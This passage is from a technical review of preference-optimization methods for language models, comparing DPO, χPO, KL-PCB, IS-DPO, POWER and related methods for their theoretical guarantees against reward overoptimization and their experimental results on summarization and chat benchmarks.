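Song and colleagues tested the theory in practice by adding a KL penalty to DPO, estimated from the policy's own unlabeled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on Reddit summaries, the penalty lowered the KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three seeds. This fits the theory but does not show that the penalty improved the gold–KL frontier, because an earlier checkpoint or a larger β might have helped as much if DPO was already past its peak at 69 nats.

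Song and colleagues acknowledge that even when KL is measured on the right responses, a small KL permits enormous density ratios on rare responses, the weakness described in the previous section. A stronger guarantee would hold even when the data cover only the best policy's responses. Earlier theoretical work achieved this through pessimism, which values a policy by a low estimate of its reward wherever the data leave the reward uncertain. Its algorithm required too much computation to run on language models, and Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to have the same effect.

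## Chi-squared preference optimization and its guarantee

Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty is too weak to make a policy pessimistic. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, support this conjecture with an example in which KL-based training fails, and they propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). χPO changes one line of DPO, and in theory this change amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Under certain assumptions, χPO is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as any policy whose responses the preference data represent well, whereas DPO has no such guarantee.

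The researchers asked whether overoptimization is unavoidable because preference data contain too little information about unfamiliar responses, or whether existing methods use the data poorly. They argue that the methods cause much of the problem. No method can find an excellent response that the data don't cover, but a method can avoid favoring an uncovered response on the chance that it is excellent.

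### How much a response's probability can grow

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and let z be a response's density ratio. The best policy under a KL penalty has z = exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Z is at least 1, so z can be as large as exp(R/β) but no larger. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become 22,026 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

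Huang and colleagues use the penalty

β × (½χ² + KL)

They halve the chi-squared divergence, while χ² here keeps its earlier meaning, the average of (z − 1)² under the reference policy. The best policy under this mixed penalty satisfies

r = β × (z + log z) + c

where c is the same for every response to a prompt. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and for that response z + log z is at most 1. No other response has a reward more than R higher, so z + log z never exceeds 1 + R/β. When z is above 1 its logarithm is positive, and therefore

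z ≤ 1 + R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11.

This is a severe limit for a language model. The KL divergence is the average of log z, so it cannot exceed log(1 + R/β), which is 2.4 nats here. Allowing the 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policy would require an R/β of about 66 million. The same β therefore restrains the policy much more in χPO than in DPO, and a comparison at equal β partly measures that difference. Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, because it cannot make any response more than N times as likely.

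### From the penalty to a training loss

DPO depends on being able to recover the reward from the policy's density ratios. A chi-squared penalty alone breaks this step, because its best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero:

z = max{0, 1 + (r − c)/β}

The earlier prompt has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With a penalty of ½βχ² and β = 0.5, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0, 0.64 and 0.36. This policy would stay the same if the first reward were any other value up to 0.2, such as −5. The policy therefore no longer determines the reward, so a loss written in terms of the policy cannot replace a loss on the reward.

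Adding the KL term repairs this. The logarithm of z falls without limit as z approaches zero, so the best policy keeps every response possible, and each reward corresponds to one value of z. For a penalty built from a convex function f of the density ratio, the general relation is r = β × f′(z) + c, where f′ is the derivative of f. The halved chi-squared divergence has f′(z) = z − 1, and KL has f′(z) = log z + 1. Their sum is

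φ(z) = z + log z

The constant c cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards, just as log Z does in DPO. The χPO loss for a pair is therefore

log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β × [φ(z of preferred response) − φ(z of rejected response)]

with m clipped to lie between −2R and 2R. Replacing φ(z) with log z and removing the clipping gives DPO.

The extra z limits how far training needs to raise a preferred response's probability. At β = 0.1, predicting a 90% preference requires a difference of about 22 between the two values of φ. If the rejected response's probability stays the same, DPO has to make the preferred one about 3.5 billion times as likely, while χPO has to make it 20 times as likely. The methods differ much less in how they lower probabilities. If the preferred response's probability stays the same, χPO has to divide the rejected one's by about 1.3 billion,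 because log z dominates when z is small. The KL part of the penalty can have any weight above 0 and up to 1 without affecting the guarantee.

### Coverage and the guarantee

The guarantee uses a coverage coefficient, which is the average density ratio over a policy's own responses:

C(π) = average over y from π of [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + χ²

A low coefficient means that the reference policy often produces the kinds of response that π produces. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy assigns to that response. This is extremely large for a long text, but a good policy doesn't have to give the same response every time. If it samples from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, its coefficient is only 100.

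Theorists distinguish two kinds of guarantee by which policies the data must cover. Under all-policy coverage, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could return, so one badly covered policy can make the guarantee useless even if nobody would want that policy. Under single-policy coverage, the amount depends only on how well the data covers the comparator, which is the policy the developer hopes to match. DPO's known guarantees require all-policy coverage.

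Suppose that the dataset has n comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every comparator π* at once:

true reward of π* − true reward of χPO's policy ≤ constant × {A√(C(π*)/n) + β × C(π*) + A²/(β × n)}

where A = V × e^(2R) × √log(|Π|/δ). Here |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent, and V limits how widely their implicit rewards can range.

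The term with β × C(π*) reflects the loss from caution, since a strong penalty keeps the policy from moving toward a comparator that differs from the reference policy. The term with A²/(β × n) reflects the loss from overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens. The two terms balance at β = A/√(n × C(π*)), where the bound is proportional to A√(C(π*)/n), so four times as much data halves it.

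A developer who does not know C(π*) can use β = A/√n, but the bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. For the policy that samples from the best 1%, the three terms add up to 111A/√n instead of 30A/√n. This is about 3.7 times as large, so matching the smaller bound would take about 14 times as much data.

### How the proof works

Fitting the χPO loss produces an implicit reward, β × φ(z). On pairs drawn from the reference policy, this reward predicts the true reward difference between two responses with a typical error s, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error can be larger on another policy's responses, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a policy π is at most s × √C(π). Laidlaw and colleagues used the same inequality in their bound for correlated proxies.

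The trained policy is also the best possible policy for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty. Its penalized score is therefore at least as high as the comparator's. So its true reward can fall short of the comparator's only if the implicit reward underrates the comparator, if the penalty holds the policy back, or if the implicit reward overrates the trained policy. The contribution from overrating, after subtracting the chi-squared penalty that the trained policy pays, is at most

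s × √C − ½β × (C − 1)

where C is the trained policy's own coverage coefficient. The error grows with the square root of C while the penalty grows with C itself, so the expression has a maximum. This is s²/(2β) + β/2, at √C = s/β. However badly the data cover the trained policy, its coverage coefficient drops out of the bound.

The penalty thus makes the policy pessimistic, because it grows quickly enough to offset the largest error that poor coverage could cause. A KL penalty grows too slowly to do this. In the earlier example of a proxy with errors of one million, the policy's coverage coefficient was about 10¹², which allows an average error of a million times s, but its KL was only 0.03 nats.

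*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) explains that the earlier pessimistic methods are impractical for a language model because they find a set of reward functions consistent with the data, then look for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. χPO does not need this set because it uses the density ratio as a rough measure of uncertainty.

### Four responses and a wrong reward model

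Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. The safe response is common and fairly good. Two others are rare, one excellent and the other worthless. The learner has only two candidate reward functions, the true one and a false one that swaps the rewards of the rare responses.

With n = 10 comparisons, the reference policy gives each of the two rare responses a probability of 5%, so there is a 12% chance that neither appears in any comparison. In that case, the data fit both reward functions equally well, and the learner may pick the false one. The table gives the resulting policies at β = 0.1.

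| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Rare and worthless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common and worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

DPO multiplies the weight of the rare worthless response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the weight of the safe response by e⁵, or about 148. The safe response is ten times as likely under the reference policy, which is far too little to offset this. χPO makes the worthless response only 5.2 times as likely as before and the safe one 1.4 times as likely, so the safe response remains the most common.

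DPO has also made the safe response much less likely, even though it is in the data and labelers usually preferred it. This is another case of the falling likelihood described in the previous section, and here the lost probability goes to a bad response.

Most of the gap in the table comes from the choice of β. With the best β chosen in hindsight for each method, DPO reaches a true reward of 0.34 (at β = 0.56) and χPO reaches 0.37 (at β = 0.14). χPO can also overoptimize. At β = 0.05, its true reward is 0.275, below the reference policy's, although DPO's is almost zero.

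The example also assumes bad luck. If a fair coin chose between the two reward functions, DPO at β = 0.1 would earn 0.97 when the coin picked the true one and 0.50 on average. χPO would earn 0.62 in the lucky case and 0.49 on average. Its caution reduces the loss in the bad case by about as much as it reduces the gain in the good case. A guarantee that covers every possible true reward makes this tradeoff, which a developer who cares only about the average result might not want.

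### How the gap grows with more data

In the researchers' example, each rare response has a reference probability of 1/(2n), so both become rarer as the dataset grows. The chance of missing both therefore stays above 12% and approaches 13.5%. The table gives the true reward in this unlucky case, with β chosen in hindsight for each method. A policy that always gave the safe response would receive a reward of 0.5.

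| Comparisons | DPO, best β | DPO, true reward | χPO, best β | χPO, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.335 | 0.14 | 0.373 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.478 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.470 | 0.05 | 0.497 |

DPO's shortfall from 0.5 is 1.3 times χPO's with 10 comparisons and about 11 times χPO's with 1,000. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for DPO and (log n)/n for χPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Because DPO with a β of about 1/log n works better as n grows, the one-prompt example doesn't establish that every β fails for DPO.

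To prove the stronger claim, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt that requires a small β. Its safe response has a reward of 0.35/log n, its other responses have a reward of zero, and the two prompts are equally common. If β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO favors the rare worthless response to the original prompt and loses at least 1/16 of a point on average. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), DPO at most doubles the odds of the safe response to the added prompt, so it gives that response no more than two-thirds of the time. The shortfall, averaged over both prompts, is then at least 0.058/log n.

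DPO's shortfall shrinks with the logarithm of n, so slowly that DPO would need about 10²⁵ comparisons to bring it below 0.001. With a million comparisons, DPO loses about 0.0057 at its best β, and χPO loses about 0.00006 at β = 0.001. But both losses are tiny, and the reward on the added prompt depends on n, so the problem differs slightly for each dataset size. The construction disproves a general guarantee for DPO but doesn't show how much DPO loses on a typical dataset.

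Adding an imitation term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely does not solve DPO's problem either. Earlier proofs established a single-policy guarantee for this combination, but they required that any average of two allowed reward functions also be allowed, a condition neural networks need not satisfy. In the example, averaging would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5, so the learner would have no reason to gamble on either. If only the two original functions are allowed, the imitation term has the same value for both resulting policies, so it cannot help the learner choose between them.

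### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires *realizability*, meaning that the network can represent the exact best policy under the mixed penalty. This is equivalent to having a reward model that can represent the true reward exactly, up to a constant for each prompt. The proxies of Gao and colleagues, many of them far smaller than the gold model, probably could not do this, and more data does not remove errors caused by limited capacity.

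The theorem also assumes that the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy and that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Preference datasets often contain responses from several other models, and the density ratio to the reference policy then no longer measures how well the data cover a response. If labelers systematically reward the wrong thing, as when they preferred copied summaries, the "true" reward in the theorem reflects that error.

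In an earlier table, 97% of policy B's responses were ones nobody had compared, yet DPO could not distinguish it from a sensible policy. The χPO loss also depends only on the compared responses, so ruling out all such policies requires the assumed limit V on implicit rewards. At β = 0.1, policy B's implicit rewards span about 10.5 points, far more than the 2 points needed when R = 1.

Huang and colleagues write that a developer can measure and control V, for example by clipping. But the clipping in the loss affects only pairs in the dataset, and they acknowledge in an appendix that enforcing the limit on the policies themselves would require checking every pair of possible responses.

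The paper's appendix also analyzes χ²-RLHF, a version with a separate reward model that avoids this assumption. It keeps the reward model's scores between 0 and R and trains the policy with a reinforcement learning method such as PPO. It subtracts β × z/(1 + ηz) from each response's score, where η is a small positive number. This penalty is close to βz when the density ratio z is moderate, and it never exceeds β/η. The guarantee has the same form, with extra terms for the limited number of training prompts and for imperfect optimization.

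The constant e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When two responses differ in reward by 5 points, people prefer the worse one only 0.7% of the time, and at 6 points only 0.2%, so distinguishing the two cases takes many labels. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the constant, e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 but about 485 million for R = 5. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a conjecture that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable with a fixed dataset.

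The number of possible policies also makes the bound hard to use as a forecast. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 11 billion. With 92,000 comparisons and every other factor set to 1, the bound would be about 350 reward points, although rewards span only 1. The real complexity of what a network learns may be far lower, but nobody has a reliable number for it. The theorem is more useful for showing that the bound doesn't depend on the coverage of policies other than the comparator.

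The guarantee does not specify which β a developer should use. For policies defined by a bounded set of reward functions, Huang and colleagues proved that a single value, β*, gives the best form of the guarantee for every comparator at once. But β* depends on the true reward and coverage of every candidate policy, and the researchers say it is unclear how to choose β* from data. As with early stopping, the developer needs some measurement of true quality.

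The single-policy guarantee also disappears when preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function describes such preferences, so the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably find such a policy from data that cover only that policy, because the learner also needs information about policies that might beat it. Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO in which the policy competes against itself. This version requires that, for any policy, the data cover an opponent that does almost as well against it as its strongest opponent does.

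### Adding pessimism to a KL penalty

These results show a weakness of KL regularization without pessimism. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary KL penalty and makes the reward estimate pessimistic. (A contextual bandit is a task with one decision per situation, such as a single response to a prompt.) The paper's algorithm, KL-PCB, fits a reward function, subtracts more from it where the data leave the reward more uncertain, and reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/β) as usual.

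When the learner estimates each response's reward separately, the subtracted amount is proportional to 1/√π_ref. In the four-response example, suppose it is 0.2/√π_ref. The rare worthless response loses 0.89 points and falls from 1 to 0.11, while the safe response loses 0.28 and falls from 0.5 to 0.22. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy now gives the safe response 96% of the time. Its true reward is 0.48, compared with 0.03 for the same penalty without pessimism. (The factor of 0.2 is made up. The theoretical formula gives a much larger one for so few data, and a very large one would favor common responses almost regardless of their reward.)

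Zhao and colleagues proved that KL-PCB needs a number of comparisons or ratings proportional to

coverage / (β × ε)

to come within ε of the best penalized score, for small enough ε. Here the coverage is that of the best penalized policy only. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as much data, whereas in Huang and colleagues' bound it takes four times as much. Their main analysis assumes noisy numerical rewards, and they extend it to pairwise comparisons. They also proved that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty.

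The proof explains why pessimism helps. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the estimated reward under some policy between the best one and the learned one. Without further information, the data would have to cover every policy in between. But a pessimistic estimate is never too high, so its only errors are underestimates. Moving from the best policy towards the learned one shifts probability away from the most underrated responses, which have the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under the best policy, so the data only have to cover that policy.

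Zhao and colleagues' analysis requires neither pessimism nor any coverage condition for penalties with strongly convex f, including chi-squared. In their simulations and a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing the reference policy's coverage affected results more under KL than under chi-squared.

These results are for the *penalized* score, which makes chi-squared look better than a comparison of true rewards would. In the four-response example, always giving the rare excellent response earns a true reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.30 and the halved chi-squared penalty is 0.95, so the penalized scores are 0.70 and 0.05. The chi-squared objective is easy to optimize from limited data partly because policies far from the reference policy score so low. Huang and colleagues' guarantee is for true reward, which is a harder problem, so it does not contradict these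 results.

The KL guarantee is also narrow because it requires coverage of the best policy under the penalty, and the developer can't choose a different comparator. In the example, that policy gives the rare excellent response 94% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of about 17.5. χPO's guarantee can use the safe response as the comparator, which has a coefficient of 2.

Later work extends this result. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives a similar result for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), also using pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proves a single-policy guarantee for PEPO, a variant of DPO. The guarantee holds at any β, but the theory covers only finite sets of prompts and responses and uses the penalized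 score.

KL-PCB is difficult to use in practice because it requires estimating uncertainty, meaning how far two reward functions that agree on the data could differ on each new response. With neural networks, this can only be approximated. One rough approximation is the disagreement within an ensemble, which Coste and colleagues subtracted from the reward. χPO is therefore appealing partly because it is convenient, since it gets some pessimism from a density ratio that DPO already computes.

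### Private and corrupted labels

The χPO theorem assumes uncorrupted labels, but labelers make mistakes, and a developer may add random errors to protect labelers' privacy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to both cases. It keeps the function z + log z and replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label.

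The squared loss limits how much a wrong label can add to the total loss. If the policy's implicit reward predicts a preference with 99% confidence and the label contradicts it, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 and the squared loss is 0.98. At 99.99% confidence, the logarithmic loss rises to 9.2, but the squared loss is still below 1. A few such labels can therefore dominate the total logarithmic loss, but not the total squared loss.

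Each label can be flipped at random with a known probability q before the developer sees it, which protects privacy because any labeler can plausibly deny having made the recorded choice. The flips move the average label towards an even split. SquareχPO corrects for this by coding the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying them by 1/(1 − 2q). With q = 25%, this factor is 2, which doubles the part of the error bound that shrinks with more data, so the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same bound.

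Corruption that follows no known pattern is more harmful. If a fraction α of the labels comes from an arbitrary source, the bound contains a term proportional to √α that does not shrink with more data. If one label in a hundred is bad, √α is 0.1, which is then multiplied by the same large constants as in χPO's guarantee. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better proof could replace √α with α, which would reduce the 0.1 to 0.01.

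The bound depends on whether the labels are corrupted before or after the privacy step. If corruption comes after, the correction also magnifies the bad labels, and the corruption term in the bound grows by a factor of √(1/(1 − 2q)), or about 1.4 at q = 25%. The errors from privacy and corruption simply add if corruption comes first.

Zhou and colleagues also cover a stronger form of privacy that protects the prompts and responses as well as the labels. The developer sees the raw data but draws the final policy at random, with better-fitting policies more likely, so that no single comparison affects the result much. Drawing from all the policies that a large network can represent is computationally infeasible, and the researchers present this part as a theoretical benchmark. The method otherwise makes the same assumptions as χPO, including realizability and the limit on implicit rewards.

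## How the alternatives performed in experiments

A new training method can improve on DPO in several ways, which papers often report as one. It can reach a higher peak quality, lose quality more slowly after the peak, or work well over a wider range of β. A developer who tunes β and keeps the best checkpoint gains only from a higher peak. A slower decline or less sensitivity to β helps a developer who has too few measurements of true quality to do that. Comparing finished policies at one β doesn't separate these benefits, because a run that peaked at 56% and fell to 38% ends with the same score as a run that never got past 38%.

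### Longer training with χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on about 92,900 preference pairs, using the same learning rate and batch size as for DPO. GPT-4o compared the finished policies' summaries with human-written ones for 512 posts. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
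|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At β = 0.05 and one epoch, a common setting for DPO, the two methods did about equally well. After four epochs, χPO had also overoptimized, but it had lost 8.5 points compared with DPO's 18. At β = 0.005, DPO collapsed within one epoch, while χPO stayed above 50% throughout. The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table are only one order of magnitude apart.

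These results are good evidence that χPO's performance declines more slowly than DPO's and is less sensitive to β, but not that it peaks higher. χPO's best score in the table is only 0.7 points above DPO's. In runs evaluated every 250 updates, DPO peaked at around half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, while χPO kept improving and leveled off in the second epoch. DPO's score after a full epoch may therefore understate its best checkpoint. The researchers also searched over four versions of χPO. If they chose the version with the best win rate in these results, and all four were equally good, that choice would raise χPO's reported score by about one standard error on average.

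At the same β, χPO's policy had a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy than DPO's, as expected from its stronger penalty. The researchers did not compare the two methods at equal KL.

### Which divergence the experiments used

Most of the χPO runs probably used a penalty weaker than chi-squared. The density ratio z of a whole response can be enormous, which sometimes made training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced z + log z with the more general function

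z^α + γ × log z

and tried α = ¼ and 1 with γ = 0.1 and 1. Their list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2, which fits the rest of the paper only if these numbers stand for 1 + α. On that reading, a single χPO result in the table (β = 0.05, two epochs) comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the other five come from the version with z^¼. The researchers expect similar guarantees for the weaker version, with an error that shrinks more slowly as the data grow, but they don't write out the proof.

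Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already extended DPO to a range of f-divergences in 2023 with a method called f-DPO. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as a special case of f-DPO with a new choice of divergence. They add that the earlier work doesn't give theoretical guidance on which divergence to prefer or show how much data each one needs.

The choice makes a large difference. The table extends the earlier comparison of DPO and χPO, in which β = 0.1 and the policy has to predict a 90% preference. It shows how much training must change the probability of one response if the other keeps its reference-policy probability.

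| Penalty | Function of z in the loss | Raise the preferred response by | Or lower the rejected response by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | log z | 3.5 billion times | 3.5 billion times |
| KL and chi-squared | z + log z | 20 times | 1.3 billion times |
| The weaker version, γ = 1 | z^¼ + log z | 27,000 times | 1.3 billion times |
| Reversed KL | −1/z | impossible | 23 times |

The weaker version allows much larger density ratios than chi-squared, but still far smaller ones than KL. Reversed KL, KL(π_ref‖π), allows even larger ratios than KL. A response's implicit reward rises by at most β however much more likely the response becomes, so the penalty does little to restrain rare responses that become common. Replacing KL with another f-divergence can therefore make overoptimization worse.

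### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO independently while introducing their own method, IS-DPO. They start from the penalty hidden inside the DPO loss. While the margin Δ is small, the loss for a pair is approximately

0.693 − ½ × βΔ + ⅛ × β²Δ²

The term with Δ favors the labeler's choice, and the term with Δ² discourages large changes. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of ½Δ² is twice the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term works as a KL penalty. But DPO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so this relation stops holding as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

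IS-DPO restores the match through importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. It multiplies each pair's loss by the density ratios of the two responses. If the preferred response has become three times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. It also caps the weights so that a few pairs can't dominate training. A cap of about 2.7 worked best.

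The weights of whole responses shrink quickly. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 5% less probable, each response keeps only 7.7% of its original probability, and the pair's weight falls to 0.006. Since the responses in preference data tend to become less likely during training, the updates shrink. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping without an evaluation set. In their summarization runs, the policy stopped at a √KL of about 5.5, or a KL of about 30 nats.

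IS-DPO's updates can fade even when the policy is bad. In the earlier example with three responses, policy B gave 97% of its probability to a response that nobody had compared. The compared pair has a weight of only 0.0008 under that policy, so IS-DPO would nearly stop training there. Reweighting can slow the drift towards such a policy, but once the policy is there, the updates are too small to bring it back.

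For the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, as did DPO with a length correction and DPO with an added supervised term. χPO avoided the decline, which supports Huang and colleagues' result with a larger model and a different judge than they used. IS-DPO also avoided the decline, at a much lower KL.

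At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and had a higher win rate. The other methods may not have reached their peak win rates at this setting. A tenfold change in β seems to affect IS-DPO's KL less than DPO's. This helps developers who can't tune β, but it makes β less useful for controlling KL. The cap on the weights provides some of that control instead, since higher caps generally allowed more KL and gave higher win rates.

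Nguyen and colleagues also plotted win rate against √KL and concluded that IS-DPO gained more from the KL it used than the other methods did. This claim is about the gold–KL frontier and is stronger than the claim that IS-DPO avoids a decline at a small β. The evidence for it comes from one summarization task and one dialogue dataset.

χPO had no consistent advantage at a more ordinary setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch. On the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred χPO's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 74.0% for IS-DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, χPO scored 6.85%, DPO 5.81% and IS-DPO 6.33%.

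### Adding a supervised term

Another proposal keeps the KL penalty and adds a supervised term to the DPO loss, so that the policy also learns to imitate the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues derived it in 2024 from a game between the policy and an opponent, who chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but scores the policy as low as possible. Training the policy to do well under whatever reward the opponent picks steers it away from responses that the data don't cover.

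This game is hard to solve directly for a language model. It is simpler if the opponent chooses the reward first, because the best policy for any fixed reward is given by an exponential formula, and the result is DPO plus the supervised term. Swapping the order is harmless when the set of allowed reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of allowed functions is also allowed. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks may not meet this condition.

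A four-response example shows what can go wrong. If we ignore the KL penalty, the most a policy can guarantee by moving first is a reward of 0.5, for instance by always giving the safe response. If the opponent chooses the reward function first, the policy can give whichever rare response that function favors and expect a reward of 1, so the derivation loses the caution it was meant to provide.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, adding the supervised term did not prevent the decline at β = 0.01. At β = 0.05, DPO with the term had a win rate of 66.5% on dialogue, below plain DPO's. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that the term helps only when the preferred responses would otherwise become too unlikely.

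### POWER

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) kept the opponent but dropped the KL penalty. Preference data often come from other models, so a response can be common under the reference policy but rare in the data. They argue that staying close to the reference policy is the wrong safeguard in such cases.

Suppose a dataset has N comparisons and a poor response appears in each with probability 1/N. The chance that it appears exactly once is at least 37%. If the competing response is better by one point, the poor one still wins 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. So there is about a 10% chance that the only evidence about the poor response is a comparison it won by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that in a case of this kind, DPO and IPO lose at least 0.15 points of reward, as does χPO with β up to ⅓. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, which assumes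 that the compared responses come from the reference policy.

Their method, POWER, rewards entropy in place of closeness to the reference policy, and gives longer responses less weight. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, with lengths |w| and |l| in tokens, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) − ηβ × log π(w)/|w|

where m = β × [log π(w)/|w| − log π(l)/|l| + 1/|w| − 1/|l|]

The last part of the loss is a supervised term with weight η. In the example, it counts how often each response was preferred, so the good response's many wins outweigh the poor one's single lucky win. With 100 comparisons, any η above 0.05 is enough.

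POWER's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the developer hopes to match, and the data can come from any model. But the guarantee applies to the game in which the policy moves first. Turning that game into the loss above requires extra conditions on the reward functions, so the method relies on the same kind of swap in the order of moves as the supervised term.

POWER does not help in the opposite case, where a good response loses its only comparison by chance. The variant POWER-DL handles this case by changing the labels during training. A pair's label starts at 1 and moves in small steps towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. In practice, that value is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded choice. If the prediction is 60% and the step size is 0.1, the label moves from 1 to 0.96. A label therefore has less influence on training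 when the policy disagrees with it.

Rashidinejad and Tian compared these methods on Llama-3-8B. In the base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations, then trained it on preference pairs written by other models, using either about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the instruct settings, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version. That model wrote the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO, an earlier method, also uses length-averaged probabilities without a reference policy, but has no supervised term.

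| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
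| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

The researchers chose the number of epochs separately for each method on validation data, so these results compare peak performance. POWER-DL did best in every column. On Arena-Hard, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, it led in three of the four settings, but χPO scored higher in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting (35.8% versus 34.8%).

The theory behind POWER explains only some of its advantage over DPO. SimPO fails in the same lucky-win example as DPO, yet it beat DPO in three columns and narrowly beat POWER in one. Averaging over length and removing the reference policy may account for much of the gain over DPO.

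χPO was 7 to 9 points behind DPO in the base settings and level with it or slightly ahead in the instruct settings. This is what its theory would suggest, since only the instruct settings use responses from the reference policy. A simpler explanation is that a strong penalty does more harm when the starting model is weak, and the base models started at 8.0% and 4.8%. Rashidinejad and Tian also used the full z + log z, not the version with z^¼ that Huang and colleagues found easier to train.

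How the researchers chose settings may have affected every method's results. They kept the policies that ranked validation pairs most accurately, but Rafailov and colleagues had found that this kind of accuracy has little relation to the quality of a policy's responses.

Chat benchmarks also do not capture some of the damage. In the HelpSteer2 base setting, DPO lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 37.1% to 32.5%, while χPO raised it to 41.7% and the supervised term raised it to 42.1%. The two cautious methods' clear advantage on these problems does not appear in their AlpacaEval scores.

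### A separate β for each pair

The methods described so far use one β for the whole dataset. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which lets β vary between preference pairs. It estimates how the policy would treat a pair if β were slightly smaller or larger, then moves β in whichever direction would separate the preferred response more clearly from the rejected one.

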